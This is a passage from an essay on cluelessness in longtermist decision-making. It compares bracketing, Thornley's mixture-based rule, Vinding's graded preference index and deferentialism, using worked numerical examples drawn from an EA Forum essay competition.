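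Vinding gives the fullest defence of research and flexible resources such as money and capable people. He argues that the record of reversals counts most against strategies that depend on one story about cause and effect, and least against those that help people discover the next reversal and respond to it. He also thinks that past discoveries have changed the verdict on specific large-scale interventions more often than on quiet capacity building. That may be because quiet strategies are safer, or because critics have spent less time looking for their dangers.

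DiGiovanni mainly objects, in the comments on Vinding's essay, that quiet work probably also has large unintended effects on lock-in events. In the example above, research whose side effects could do more than 3 units of harm would no longer beat doing nothing on every function. Vinding agrees that the side effects may be large and the strategies far from robust. He defends them by rejecting the maximality rule and allowing one option to be better than another to some degree. The essay shared second prize in the EA Forum's competition, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, reported in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the entries had not significantly changed their minds.

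### Simulated agents that explore

*The Learning Trap* keeps the maximality rule and examines whether exploring can satisfy it. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code for its three simulations. The person who entered the essay in the competition reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents repeatedly choose between a safe option worth nothing and ten interventions, about half of them harmful, and get noisy feedback on whatever they try. Over 500 steps, an agent with precise credences gained about 661 units on average. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among the options it couldn't rank gained about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same imprecise credences but took the safe option unless an intervention was clearly better. In 300 runs it never tried an intervention, so it learned nothing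 and gained nothing.

In the second simulation, which removes the feedback, best guesses do no better than coin flips. The essay concedes that the sceptics are right about isolated decisions of this kind.

In the third, an agent can stay in a familiar field, which yields 1 unit a step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field yields 2 units a step. Otherwise, the agent pays a single cost of 50, loses one step and returns. Over *T* steps, the expected advantage of exploring is

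*p* × *T* − (1 − *p*) × 51

If *p* could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring is better on every function once *T* is above 289. The essay sets *T* at 500, so the worst case is a gain of about 32.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody knows *T*. If *T* could be as low as 100, the worst case is a loss of about 28, and exploring and staying are incomparable again. He also points out that explorers have to find all the new considerations that could change the sign, not just some of them, which might take an extremely long time. He adds that he never recommended inaction as a default.

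Mistakes in the simulation also do unusually little harm. If a harmful visit wiped out everything the agent could have earned, as extinction would, exploring would risk about *T* units to gain *T*. Exploring would then be worthwhile only if the probability of success were above one half, however long the horizon. The result therefore supports cautious research much more strongly than it supports trying out large interventions to see what happens.

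Quiet, selectively shared research comes closest to being an exception. Before counting side effects, a disciplined researcher can't expect to do worse than doing nothing on any function, and the harms DiGiovanni describes are much more speculative than an arms race or a political backlash. But he doesn't have to show that they are likely. If the research slightly raises the risk of extinction on even one reasonable function, that may be enough to prevent ranking it above doing nothing. The benefit also depends on eventually finding an intervention that every function favours. If none exists, the disciplined researcher never acts, and her research has only costs and side effects.

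## Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

A donor who can't tell whether bednets or wishes have better total consequences still knows that bednets protect children from malaria. Many people think that is reason enough to buy them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a theory of choice called bracketing, in which one sets aside the effects one is clueless about and chooses based on the rest. DiGiovanni co-authored the paper but has doubts about the idea.

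Unlike someone who thinks unknown effects cancel, someone who brackets chooses the bednets without expecting them to have better total consequences. She therefore rejects the first step of DiGiovanni's argument, which requires that expectation. Bracketing also doesn't discount effects for being distant, so it can set aside an unclear effect next week and keep a clear one a century away.

### A worked example

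Kollin and colleagues simplify Mogensen's example of two charities. Future generations get −100 units of value if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 after a gift of bednets (the paper's range starts at 0.3, and the reason for the change is given below).

| | Bednets | Make-A-Wish | Advantage of bednets |
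|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sick child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 35 | 5 | −75 to 30 |
| Total | −60 to 45 | 6 | −66 to 39 |

The total doesn't settle which gift is better. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations, and the effects on the two children then favour the bednets by 9 units.

A donor who thinks unknown effects cancel would also choose the bednets, but she would respond differently to new evidence. If a study lowered every estimate of the bednets' effect on the future by 20 units, and she had put that effect at zero, she would have to put it at −20 and switch to Make-A-Wish. Someone who brackets would continue to ignore the effect, because the estimates would still include both negative and positive values, from −95 to 10.

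The formal rule compares groups of people. It counts one option as better than another for a group if no probability function in the representor gives the first option a lower expected total for that group and at least one gives it a higher expected total. The rule then has three steps.

1. Find every group for which one option is better or the two are exactly equal.
2. Discard any group that is part of a larger group of this kind.
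3. Rank A above B if A is at least as good for every remaining group and better for at least one. If the remaining groups disagree, leave A and B unranked.

In the example, the options are comparable for each child separately and for the two together, so the two children form the only remaining group.

With the paper's range of 0.3 to 0.8, the rule doesn't give the verdict that Kollin and colleagues report. Future generations then never do better with the bednets and usually do worse, so the effect on them is clear. The group made up of the sick child and future generations favours Make-A-Wish, and the group made up of the two children favours the bednets, so the rule leaves the gifts unranked. Starting the range at 0.29 fixes the error and gives the intended verdict, and Kollin and colleagues say the exact numbers are largely unimportant. But the error shows that bracketing's verdict, like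 the maximality rule's, can depend on exactly where a range ends.

### Asking individuals or groups

Kollin and colleagues call this rule top-down bracketing. They also describe a bottom-up version, in which one judges which option is better for each individual, sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. Both versions favour the bednets in the table above, but they can give different answers in other cases.

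Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara will receive the following amounts, and the evidence allows any probability of rain from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, no rain | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, no rain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann does better under A. Ben does better under A only if the chance of rain is above two-thirds, and Cara only if it is below one-third. The bottom-up version therefore drops Ben and Cara and chooses A. The top-down version chooses B, because the three together get 20 under B and 11 under A, whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

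*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, an essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) that shared second prize in the EA Forum's competition, defends choosing A. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann could object to B because of her own welfare, while neither Ben nor Cara has grounds to object to either option. Choosing B for the sake of a total would then override the only person with a complaint. The essay also asks why, in the top-down version, a group of one should be able to block a verdict that a group of nearly everyone supports.

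To support its focus on individuals, the essay borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still one person at each level, so a comparison that ignores identities shows no improvement, even though everyone is better off. This is a good objection to ignoring identities, but it is weaker support for choosing A, because the top-down version also takes into account who belongs to each group, and the totals of 11 and 20 are finite.

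Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, raises a more direct difficulty in *Results*. We can use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 units under option B. Twiggy is Cara if it rains and Ben if it doesn't, and either way gets nothing under A, so choosing A is certain to leave Twiggy 20 units worse off. If the bottom-up version counts Ann, Twiggy and the remaining person, A is better by 1 for Ann, worse by 20 for Twiggy and better by 10 for the other person, so B is better by 9 overall. The verdict has changed only because the people are labelled differently. Ordinary names are a more natural way to pick out Ben and Cara, but nobody can name people who will live centuries from now.

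### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle. In the next example, the evidence again allows any probability of rain.

| | First person | Second person, rain | Second person, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Bracketing ranks A above B, and B above C, because only the first person's gain is clear in each comparison. But it ranks C above A, because the second person gains at least 8 units in any weather and the first loses only 2. The ranking is circular because bracketing sets aside the second person in the first two comparisons but counts them in the third.

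Circular rankings expose a person to money pumps, as critics say incomplete preferences do. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have her compare whole plans. She first rules out any plan that requires a choice with clearly worse total consequences, then applies bracketing to the rest. This prevents the losses but sometimes requires a step that bracketing would reject if applied to that step alone. They also admit that the method may not always recommend gathering information that would show her which effects to stop ignoring. A longtermist who favours quiet research would need a better account of when to gather information.

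### People who may never exist

The donation example treats future generations as a single unit, but they are many separate people. Most of them will exist only if the donor makes a particular choice, because small delays change which children parents conceive. Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper and another of the judges, thinks this could prevent either version from guiding decisions.

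He imagines Alice, who will have a happy life in some futures where the donor chooses A but will never exist if the donor chooses B. If not existing counts as zero welfare, A is clearly better for Alice, so bracketing can't set her aside. Likewise, A is better for every other happy person who might exist only after A, and B is better for every happy person who might exist only after B. The bottom-up version then has to add up effects on huge numbers of people on both sides, and the total is unclear again. In the top-down version, the two sets of people form groups for which different choices are better.

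One way out is to say that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, so the comparison is unclear for Alice and bracketing drops her. Impartial Partially rejects this because it would also drop someone who would exist only to suffer terribly. Suppose choosing A would certainly save Mel from malaria, which is worth 5, and would create a person with a welfare of −10 with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. The total expected effect is between −5 and 5. Impartial Partially argues that an altruist should have no preference in this case, and that a theory shouldn't supply an answer when the effects on people don't support one.

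This is consistent, but it gives up much of what made bracketing attractive. DiGiovanni replied that a theory can be correct without giving practical advice, but that the essay had promised advice. In *Results*, he says it moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he remains pessimistic about its use. A malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we are still clueless about the balance.

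Michael St. Jules suggests matching people across possible futures with their closest counterparts, for example by common ancestry. If Alice's counterpart after B is another happy person, it may be unclear which choice is better for the pair, and bracketing can ignore them both. A similar solution compares places instead. A region of Earth in the year 3000 might contain one happy person after A and a different one after B, and nobody knows which is more likely, so bracketing can ignore the region. Clifton thinks comparing places is much more likely to produce usable verdicts than comparing people, but he points out that places don't seem to matter morally.

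### How the grouping changes the answer

Before the bracketing paper appeared, DiGiovanni objected that there are many ways to divide an action's effects. A donor may be confident that bednets save lives and clueless about everything else. But she may be equally confident that there is some possible future with an astronomical number of happy people that the donation makes less likely by slightly raising the risk of extinction. She could then count that effect and call herself clueless about the rest.

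Suppose the effect on future generations of the donation in the earlier example has two parts. The donation does between 10 and 45 units of harm by making one vast happy future less likely. Its other future effects range from −30 to 40 units. The total ranges from −75 to 30, as before.

| Effects kept | Effects set aside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The two children: 9 | All future effects: −75 to 30 | Bednets |
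| Lower chance of the vast future: −45 to −10 | Everything else, including the children: −21 to 49 | Make-A-Wish |

The estimates are the same in both rows, but the verdicts are opposite.

The formal theory does not allow this kind of selection, because the donor must first choose the units, such as people or places, and then count all the effects on each of them. The top-down version also considers every group that remains after its second step, so nobody can select a convenient one. Impartial Partially argues that individual people are the right units because they are what altruists care about. This is a good answer to someone who isolates a single chain of cause and effect, but it doesn't remove the vast future from the comparison. The happy people who would live in that future are individuals too, and they may count against the donation if it makes their existence less likely.

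DiGiovanni also doubts that a bracketed verdict is morally urgent, since he still cares about the effects it leaves out. Impartial Partially replies that ordinary uncertainty would raise the same doubt. Suppose an action saves a life and has an exactly even chance of causing a vast benefit or an equally vast harm. We would still feel strongly that we should save the life, although the other effect matters far more. But in that case we expect the total consequences to be better by one life, whereas when we bracket, some reasonable probability functions imply that saving the life does enormous harm in expectation, which could make a conscientious person hesitate.

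### What bracketing would recommend

If bracketing works, it appears to favour helping people and animals in the near future. Kollin and colleagues argue that we are usually more clueless about distant effects than immediate ones. They don't think targeting lock-in events avoids the problem, because such efforts can backfire.

Bracketing doesn't exclude all work on catastrophic risks. One critic pointed out that if AI might soon kill the people who receive bednets, AI safety work affects people alive today, and bracketing gives no general reason to set them aside. DiGiovanni answered that someone would first have to show that a particular project lowers the risk, which he doubts. Even then, he expects the best animal-welfare work to do more good for those whom bracketing doesn't set aside.

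Near-term work can backfire as well, so DiGiovanni proposes a three-step test for animal-welfare projects. The advocate first identifies the effects, both harmful and beneficial, that she has reason to include in her decision. She then checks that the benefits outweigh the harms on every reasonable weighting. Finally, she checks that they still do after allowing for effects she hasn't thought of, which are more likely when a project works through a long or unfamiliar chain of causes.

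A campaign for better treatment of chickens may fail the second test. If the reform raises the price of chicken, people may eat more fish and shrimp. In DiGiovanni's illustration, the reform removes between 5% and 30% of each chicken's suffering, but for every year of chicken life it affects, it adds between 0.005 and 0.25 years of suffering for farmed fish and shrimp. If a year counts equally for each species, the result ranges from a 29.5% reduction in suffering to a 20% increase. Bracketing doesn't help, because the reform is clearly good for the chickens and clearly bad for the fish and shrimp. Many of these animals also haven't been born yet, so Alice's problem arises again.

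DiGiovanni tentatively favours more humane slaughter of farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp. These farms use little land, so changing them has less effect on wild animals. If higher prices lead people to eat larger animals instead, fewer animals die for the same amount of food. But he accepts that we might still be clueless about this switch if we can't say how much a shrimp's suffering matters compared with a larger animal's. A donation might also free another donor to fund something harmful.

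### When consequences don't decide

Where we can't judge an act by its impartial consequences, DiGiovanni relies on other moral reasons, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion. This needs an argument, because someone who gives weight to several moral views might find that cluelessness about one leaves her clueless overall. Suppose she gives equal weight to honesty and impartial consequences, and a lie scores −10 on the first and anywhere from −100 to 100 on the second. The average ranges from −55 to 45, so she can't conclude that she should avoid lying.

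DiGiovanni's solution is to apply bracketing to moral views instead of people. A view that ranks neither option higher gives no grounds for complaint about either, so she can set it aside and follow honesty. Impartial Partially observes that this reasoning better fits the bottom-up version, which considers each view separately. DiGiovanni's actual rule is top-down and may keep an undecided view if combining it with others produces a clear total.

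Other moral views may also have problems with unforeseeable effects. A thesis by Williamson (2022) responds to the "Paralysis Argument" of Mogensen and MacAskill, who argue that even driving to the shops changes who will be born and who will die in accidents, so a strict rule against causing harm could forbid nearly everything we do. A rule against lying is less vulnerable, because people usually know when they are lying.

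But the result of bracketing also depends on how a person groups her reasons. In an entry for the EA Forum's event, Ameenah argues that DiGiovanni needs a rule for dividing up moral views, and that his case for near-term causes fails once he has one. For example, suppose a charity worker discovers that a colleague has exaggerated the charity's results. Honesty favours telling the donors by 2 to 10 units, loyalty favours silence by 2 to 10, and compassion for the colleague favours silence by 1. If she treats honesty and loyalty as a single view, it ranges from favouring telling by 8 units to favouring silence by 8, so she sets it aside and stays silent out of compassion. If she treats them as separate views, each gives a clear answer, but the answers conflict and bracketing doesn't tell her what to do.

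## Other rules for choosing between incomparable options

Bracketing gives guidance by leaving some effects out. Other critics of DiGiovanni keep every effect and the imprecise credences, but add to or replace the maximality rule. That rule ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected value on every probability function in the representor.

Two such proposals won prizes in the EA Forum's 2026 competition, which attracted 76 essays, according to *Results*. Elliott Thornley won first prize, and Vinding shared second. The entries did not significantly change the three judges' minds, and the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. All three judges have written about why we may be clueless, so their overall verdict is weak evidence against the essays, and their specific objections are more useful.

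### A coin toss that beats a sure thing

Thornley imagines someone so clueless about a claim, X, that some probability functions in her representor give it a probability below 1% and others above 99%. She can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. She can also toss a fair coin and take the first bet on heads and the second on tails. The table shows the expected number of lives saved.

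| Probability of X | 100 lives if true | 100 lives if false | One life for certain | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

Each bet is worth less than the certain life on one of the rows, so the maximality rule ranks neither bet above the certain life. But the coin toss has an even chance of picking the winning bet whether or not X is true. It is therefore worth 50 lives on every row, and the rule ranks it above the certain life.

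Thornley calls an option nowhere-optimal if no function in the representor gives it the highest expected value. Saving one life is nowhere-optimal because, on each function, one of the bets is worth at least 50. Mathematicians have proved that for any nowhere-optimal option, some random mixture of the available options has higher expected value on every function. The proof requires a finite number of options and a convex representor, meaning one that contains every weighted average of the functions in it.

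He concludes that choosing the certain life seems wrong even without a coin, so someone may be justified in preferring a bet without expecting it to have better total consequences, contrary to DiGiovanni's first premise. He also concludes that even if all the premises are true, impartial consequences can still justify some preferences, such as preferring the coin toss to the certain life.

Suppose a donor can afford only one of the two projects in the earlier hedge, the alignment project worth 3 + *x* or the testing campaign worth 3 − *x*. Tossing a coin between them is worth 3 on every function, so she has reason to do that instead of nothing. She needs to know as much about the side effects as she did for the hedge.

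### Being best on one function

A donor may know that some mixture beats an option without being able to find that mixture, because it might spread small probabilities over a huge number of actions. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that doesn't require finding it. Under this rule, the donor must not choose a nowhere-optimal option, but may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one function, since no alternative, mixed or not, can beat it on every function. The rule doesn't cover options that tie for best but are never uniquely best.

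She can find a permitted option by taking the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, and choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Thornley says this takes clueless people "almost back to where we began", since they choose a probability function and maximise expected value. A commenter objected that she could use one function today and another tomorrow, and could claim only that her choice isn't forbidden. Thornley agreed that he might have overstated the similarity.

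The rule may also settle very little. In another entrant's example, the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe is between 45% and 65%. Suppose that supporting a pause gains 100 units if a pause reduces the risk and loses 100 if it doesn't, that opposing one does the reverse, and that either campaign uses up 1 unit.

| Probability that a pause reduces the risk | Support a pause | Oppose a pause | Do nothing |
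|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −11 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 65% | 29 | −31 | 0 |

Each option is uniquely best on one row, so Thornley's rule permits all three. It forbids tossing a coin between the two campaigns, which is worth −1 on every function. The rule still permits doing nothing because a convex representor that contains functions favouring each campaign also contains one in between, on which both campaigns are worse than doing nothing.

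Clifton's main objection is that being best on one function is "a very thin form of support". Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function but terrible on another, under which one should leave and campaign for a pause. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views. For example, he thinks an action that common-sense morality strongly favours should at least be permissible, even if it is not best on any function.

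Thornley can accept that, because his rule concerns only impartial consequences. He compares the case to refusing to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, which is wrong judged by consequences alone, though it may be permissible overall. But if other moral views can so easily outweigh such weak support, the rule will rarely give anyone a decisive reason to choose a longtermist intervention.

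### A cent more or a cent less

Thornley argues that real actions are nowhere-optimal, using the example of a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how thinking about the evidence could convince her that $5 is better than both. He concludes that the donation is nowhere-optimal and proposes comparing other actions with their close alternatives in the same way, which he calls the "flanking variants" test.

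Jim Buhler objected that the test would rule out giving any amount to any organisation. Thornley replied that extreme actions, such as donating all one's money, could pass, because nobody can give more. But he accepted that the test might rule out even these if one also compared donating everything now with donating it a millisecond earlier or later.

Another commenter found a more basic mistake. An option is nowhere-optimal only if, on every function, some alternative is strictly better. The test shows at most that $5 is not strictly better than both of its neighbours. Suppose the donor can give nothing, $5 or $10, and each dollar does *d* units of good. Giving $10 is best if *d* is positive, and giving nothing is best if *d* is negative, so $5 is never uniquely best. But if *d* is zero on some function, all three options tie there, so $5 is not nowhere-optimal. Tossing a coin between nothing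 and $10 is also worth 5*d*, so the mixture doesn't beat giving $5.

Thornley accepted the criticism and said the test "doesn't actually work to rule out actions". He now suggests asking whether ideal reflection could lead someone to judge an action the best available, or joint best. He thinks the answer is no in his own case, but admits this question is much harder to answer. His imaginary example still shows how a clueless person could have a justified preference, but without the test he has no easy way to identify a real intervention that a mixture beats, let alone one everybody should fund.

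### Preferences that come in degrees

Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees by imagining beings who face torture for life. Someone can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The maximality rule permits doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then ruled out the extra nanosecond, the rule would suddenly favour the action, even though far stronger evidence for it had made no difference before.

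He proposes a simple index as one way to measure these degrees. If A has a higher expected value than B on every function, the index is 1. If neither option wins on every function, the index is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

A positive result favours A, a negative one favours B, and the size shows how strongly.

Suppose A's expected value ranges from 1 to 10,000 and B's from −10,000 to 1.0001. The midpoints differ by 9,999.99995 and the half-widths add up to 10,000.00005, so the index is about 0.99999999. A rule that used only the ranges and required all of A's values to exceed all of B's would favor neither option, because the ranges overlap by 0.0001.

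The maximality rule might still rank them, because it compares the options on each function separately. The next table shows two ways to produce the same ranges.

| | First function | Second function | Verdict under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | |
| B, if it rises with A | −10,000 | 1.0001 | A is better |
| B, if it falls as A rises | 1.0001 | −10,000 | Incomparable |

If B's value rises with A's, A is better by about 10,000 on both functions. If B's value falls as A's rises, B is better by 0.0001 on the first function and A is better by 20,000 on the second. Vinding's complaint applies only in the second case, where B's tiny advantage on the first function prevents A from being ranked above B.

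In the pause example, the expected value of supporting a pause ranges from −11 to 29, so its index against doing nothing is 9/20, or 0.45. The index for opposing it is −0.55. A guaranteed bonus of 2 units would raise the index for supporting a pause to 0.55 but would make no difference under the maximality rule. In Thornley's example, each bet beats the certain life to a degree of about 0.99, without the need for a coin.

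The index doesn't always favour longtermist work. DiGiovanni's model of AI control produced three pairs of favourable and unfavourable totals. If each pair marks the ends of a range, the index for AI control compared with doing nothing is −0.36, −0.80 and 0.54 respectively. His inputs were wild guesses, so these results aren't evidence against AI control, but they show that choosing a graded rule doesn't settle whether to fund it.

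Vinding argues that we need only find some long-term strategies that look better than others, and can then bet on each in proportion to the strength of the case for it. His tentative suggestions include quiet research, making future AI systems cooperative, and strengthening peaceful bargaining between powerful groups. He gives reasons for these suggestions but no ranges from which to calculate an index.

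### Vague edges and unchanged background

The index depends on the ends of each range, which are often the hardest figures to justify. In the pause example, lowering the bottom of the probability range from 45% to 35% lowers the index for supporting the pause from 0.45 to −0.03. Clifton thinks the boundaries of our representors are "hopelessly fuzzy", so that we couldn't say whether one action is better than another even to some degree. DiGiovanni likewise sees no reason to think that either end of an intervention's range is further from zero than the other.

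Vinding replies that a graded rule leaves far fewer pairs undecided than maximality does, and that even a vague degree changes a little with new evidence. This reply is convincing in the torture example, where one end of the range is almost zero. It helps less with longtermist interventions, whose possible gains and losses are both enormous and hard to estimate.

A commenter questioned whether the midpoint means anything, arguing that if each function is just one acceptable way to represent the evidence, those in the middle deserve no more weight than those at the edges. Vinding replied that people can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they couldn't also distinguish degrees of plausibility. On a related point, Mogensen wanted a clearer account of what a degree of preference would be, since the maximality rule is supposed to determine whether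 to prefer A to B, which looks like a yes-or-no question.

The index can also violate independence, the principle that adding the same consequences to both options should not change their ranking. Vinding himself gives an example with four probability functions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
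| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

The index favours A by 0.5 without the background and B by 0.5 with it, although the choice has no effect on the background and the gap between A and B on each function stays the same. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable, because the comparison concerns total outcomes. But this dependence on the background would make matters worse for a longtermist, who would have to estimate the value of the whole universe before comparing two grants, even though a single grant leaves most of it unchanged.

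Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the differences between the options. In this example the differences range from −1 to 1 with or without the background, so the midpoint is zero either way. However, this rule can rank options in a circle. For example, A could be better than B by 2 units on one of three functions and worse by 1 on the other two, with the same true of B against C and of C against A, each favoured by a different function. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid such circles.

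### Deferring to a better-informed self

Clifton has another objection to Thornley's argument. Someone who prefers the coin toss to the certain life knows that, however the coin lands, she will then have no preference between the resulting bet and the certain life. If she will have no preference once she knows more, perhaps she is allowed to have none now.

Philosophers have debated this question using a puzzle from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it as a choice of holidays. Someone has no preference between a skiing trip and a beach trip, and adding $20 to either one doesn't change that. A fair coin determines what is in two closed boxes.

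| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Skiing trip and $20 | Beach trip and $20 |
| Right box | Beach trip | Skiing trip |

The left box offers the same chance of each trip as the right one, plus $20, which seems a good reason to take it. But if she looked inside both boxes, she would find two holidays and prefer neither. Deferentialists say she may therefore take either box, while prospectists say she should compare the chances each box gives her and take the left one. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that deferentialism sounds "very well-motivated", though Hare argues that prospectism can be motivated too.

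Deference would let a sceptic leave the certain life and the coin toss unranked, but Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show in *Share the Sugar* that it has a drawback. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is made slightly better. Suppose also that a coin toss determines which life each of two people will have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
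| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Better artist | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Better artist | Banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two artists with better lives or two bankers, and neither result is comparable with one artist and one banker. Under a principle called Negative Dominance, a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than one of the other's, so Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. Yet Lottery 2 is better for everyone affected, because it gives each person the same chance of a banker's life and replaces the chance of an artist's life with an equal chance of a better one.

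Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability. They think people who want to keep incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, and deferentialism with it. For those who treat incomparability as indecision between several complete rankings, they suggest a weaker principle. On each ranking, the better lottery must have a result that is better than one of the other lottery's results, though the result may differ between rankings. If artists' lives are at least as good as bankers', that result is the two better artists, and if bankers' lives are better, it is the two bankers.

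Thornley's coin toss passes a similar test, since on every function one of the two bets beats saving one life for certain, though which bet does so depends on the function. The parallel is imperfect, because saving 100 lives is plainly better than saving one and the person lacks only evidence about X. The two lotteries therefore give some reason to doubt deference in Thornley's example, but they don't prove that it fails there.

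The conflict may also show less about incomparability than it seems to. With no upper limit on the number of people, Negative Dominance can conflict with doing what is better for each person even if everything is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which everyone who might exist would have a two-thirds chance of a good life, but total welfare is certain to be negative because the people with bad lives always outnumber the others by one. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the lottery worse for each person, but total welfare is then certain to be positive. One of the two principles must therefore fail in such cases, which is a reason to trust both a little less elsewhere.

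*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies a further drawback. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of gaining 4 units in one respect and losing 2 in another, or the reverse, for an average gain of 1 in each. Someone who can't weigh the two respects against each other may think neither result better than no change, and Negative Dominance then rules out preferring the lottery. The paper's theory keeps Negative Dominance but weakens a form of independence closely related to the one Vinding's index violates. This result is awkward for Clifton, who wants to avoid both required preferences for mixtures and violations of independence. He admits that he has no better rule and expects any repair to have significant drawbacks.

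He does suggest one possible repair, which is to add to the representor some functions on which the coin tends to pick the losing bet. The coin toss would then be worth less than the certain life on those functions, so the maximality rule would no longer rank the toss higher. Thornley replied that nobody could come to believe in such a link just by reflecting on the evidence. Clifton answered that the extra functions might describe how a person chooses rather than what she believes.

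DiGiovanni says his argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an idealised self, so rejecting deference would not refute it. Deference only makes more choices permissible, so it doesn't favour any intervention. Rejecting it can give donors a reason to give in a few special cases. Suppose a fund will toss a coin to choose between paying for the alignment project and the testing campaign. A donor who rejects deference has reason to give before the toss, because the gift is then worth 3 on every function. She loses that reason once she learns which project the fund has chosen.
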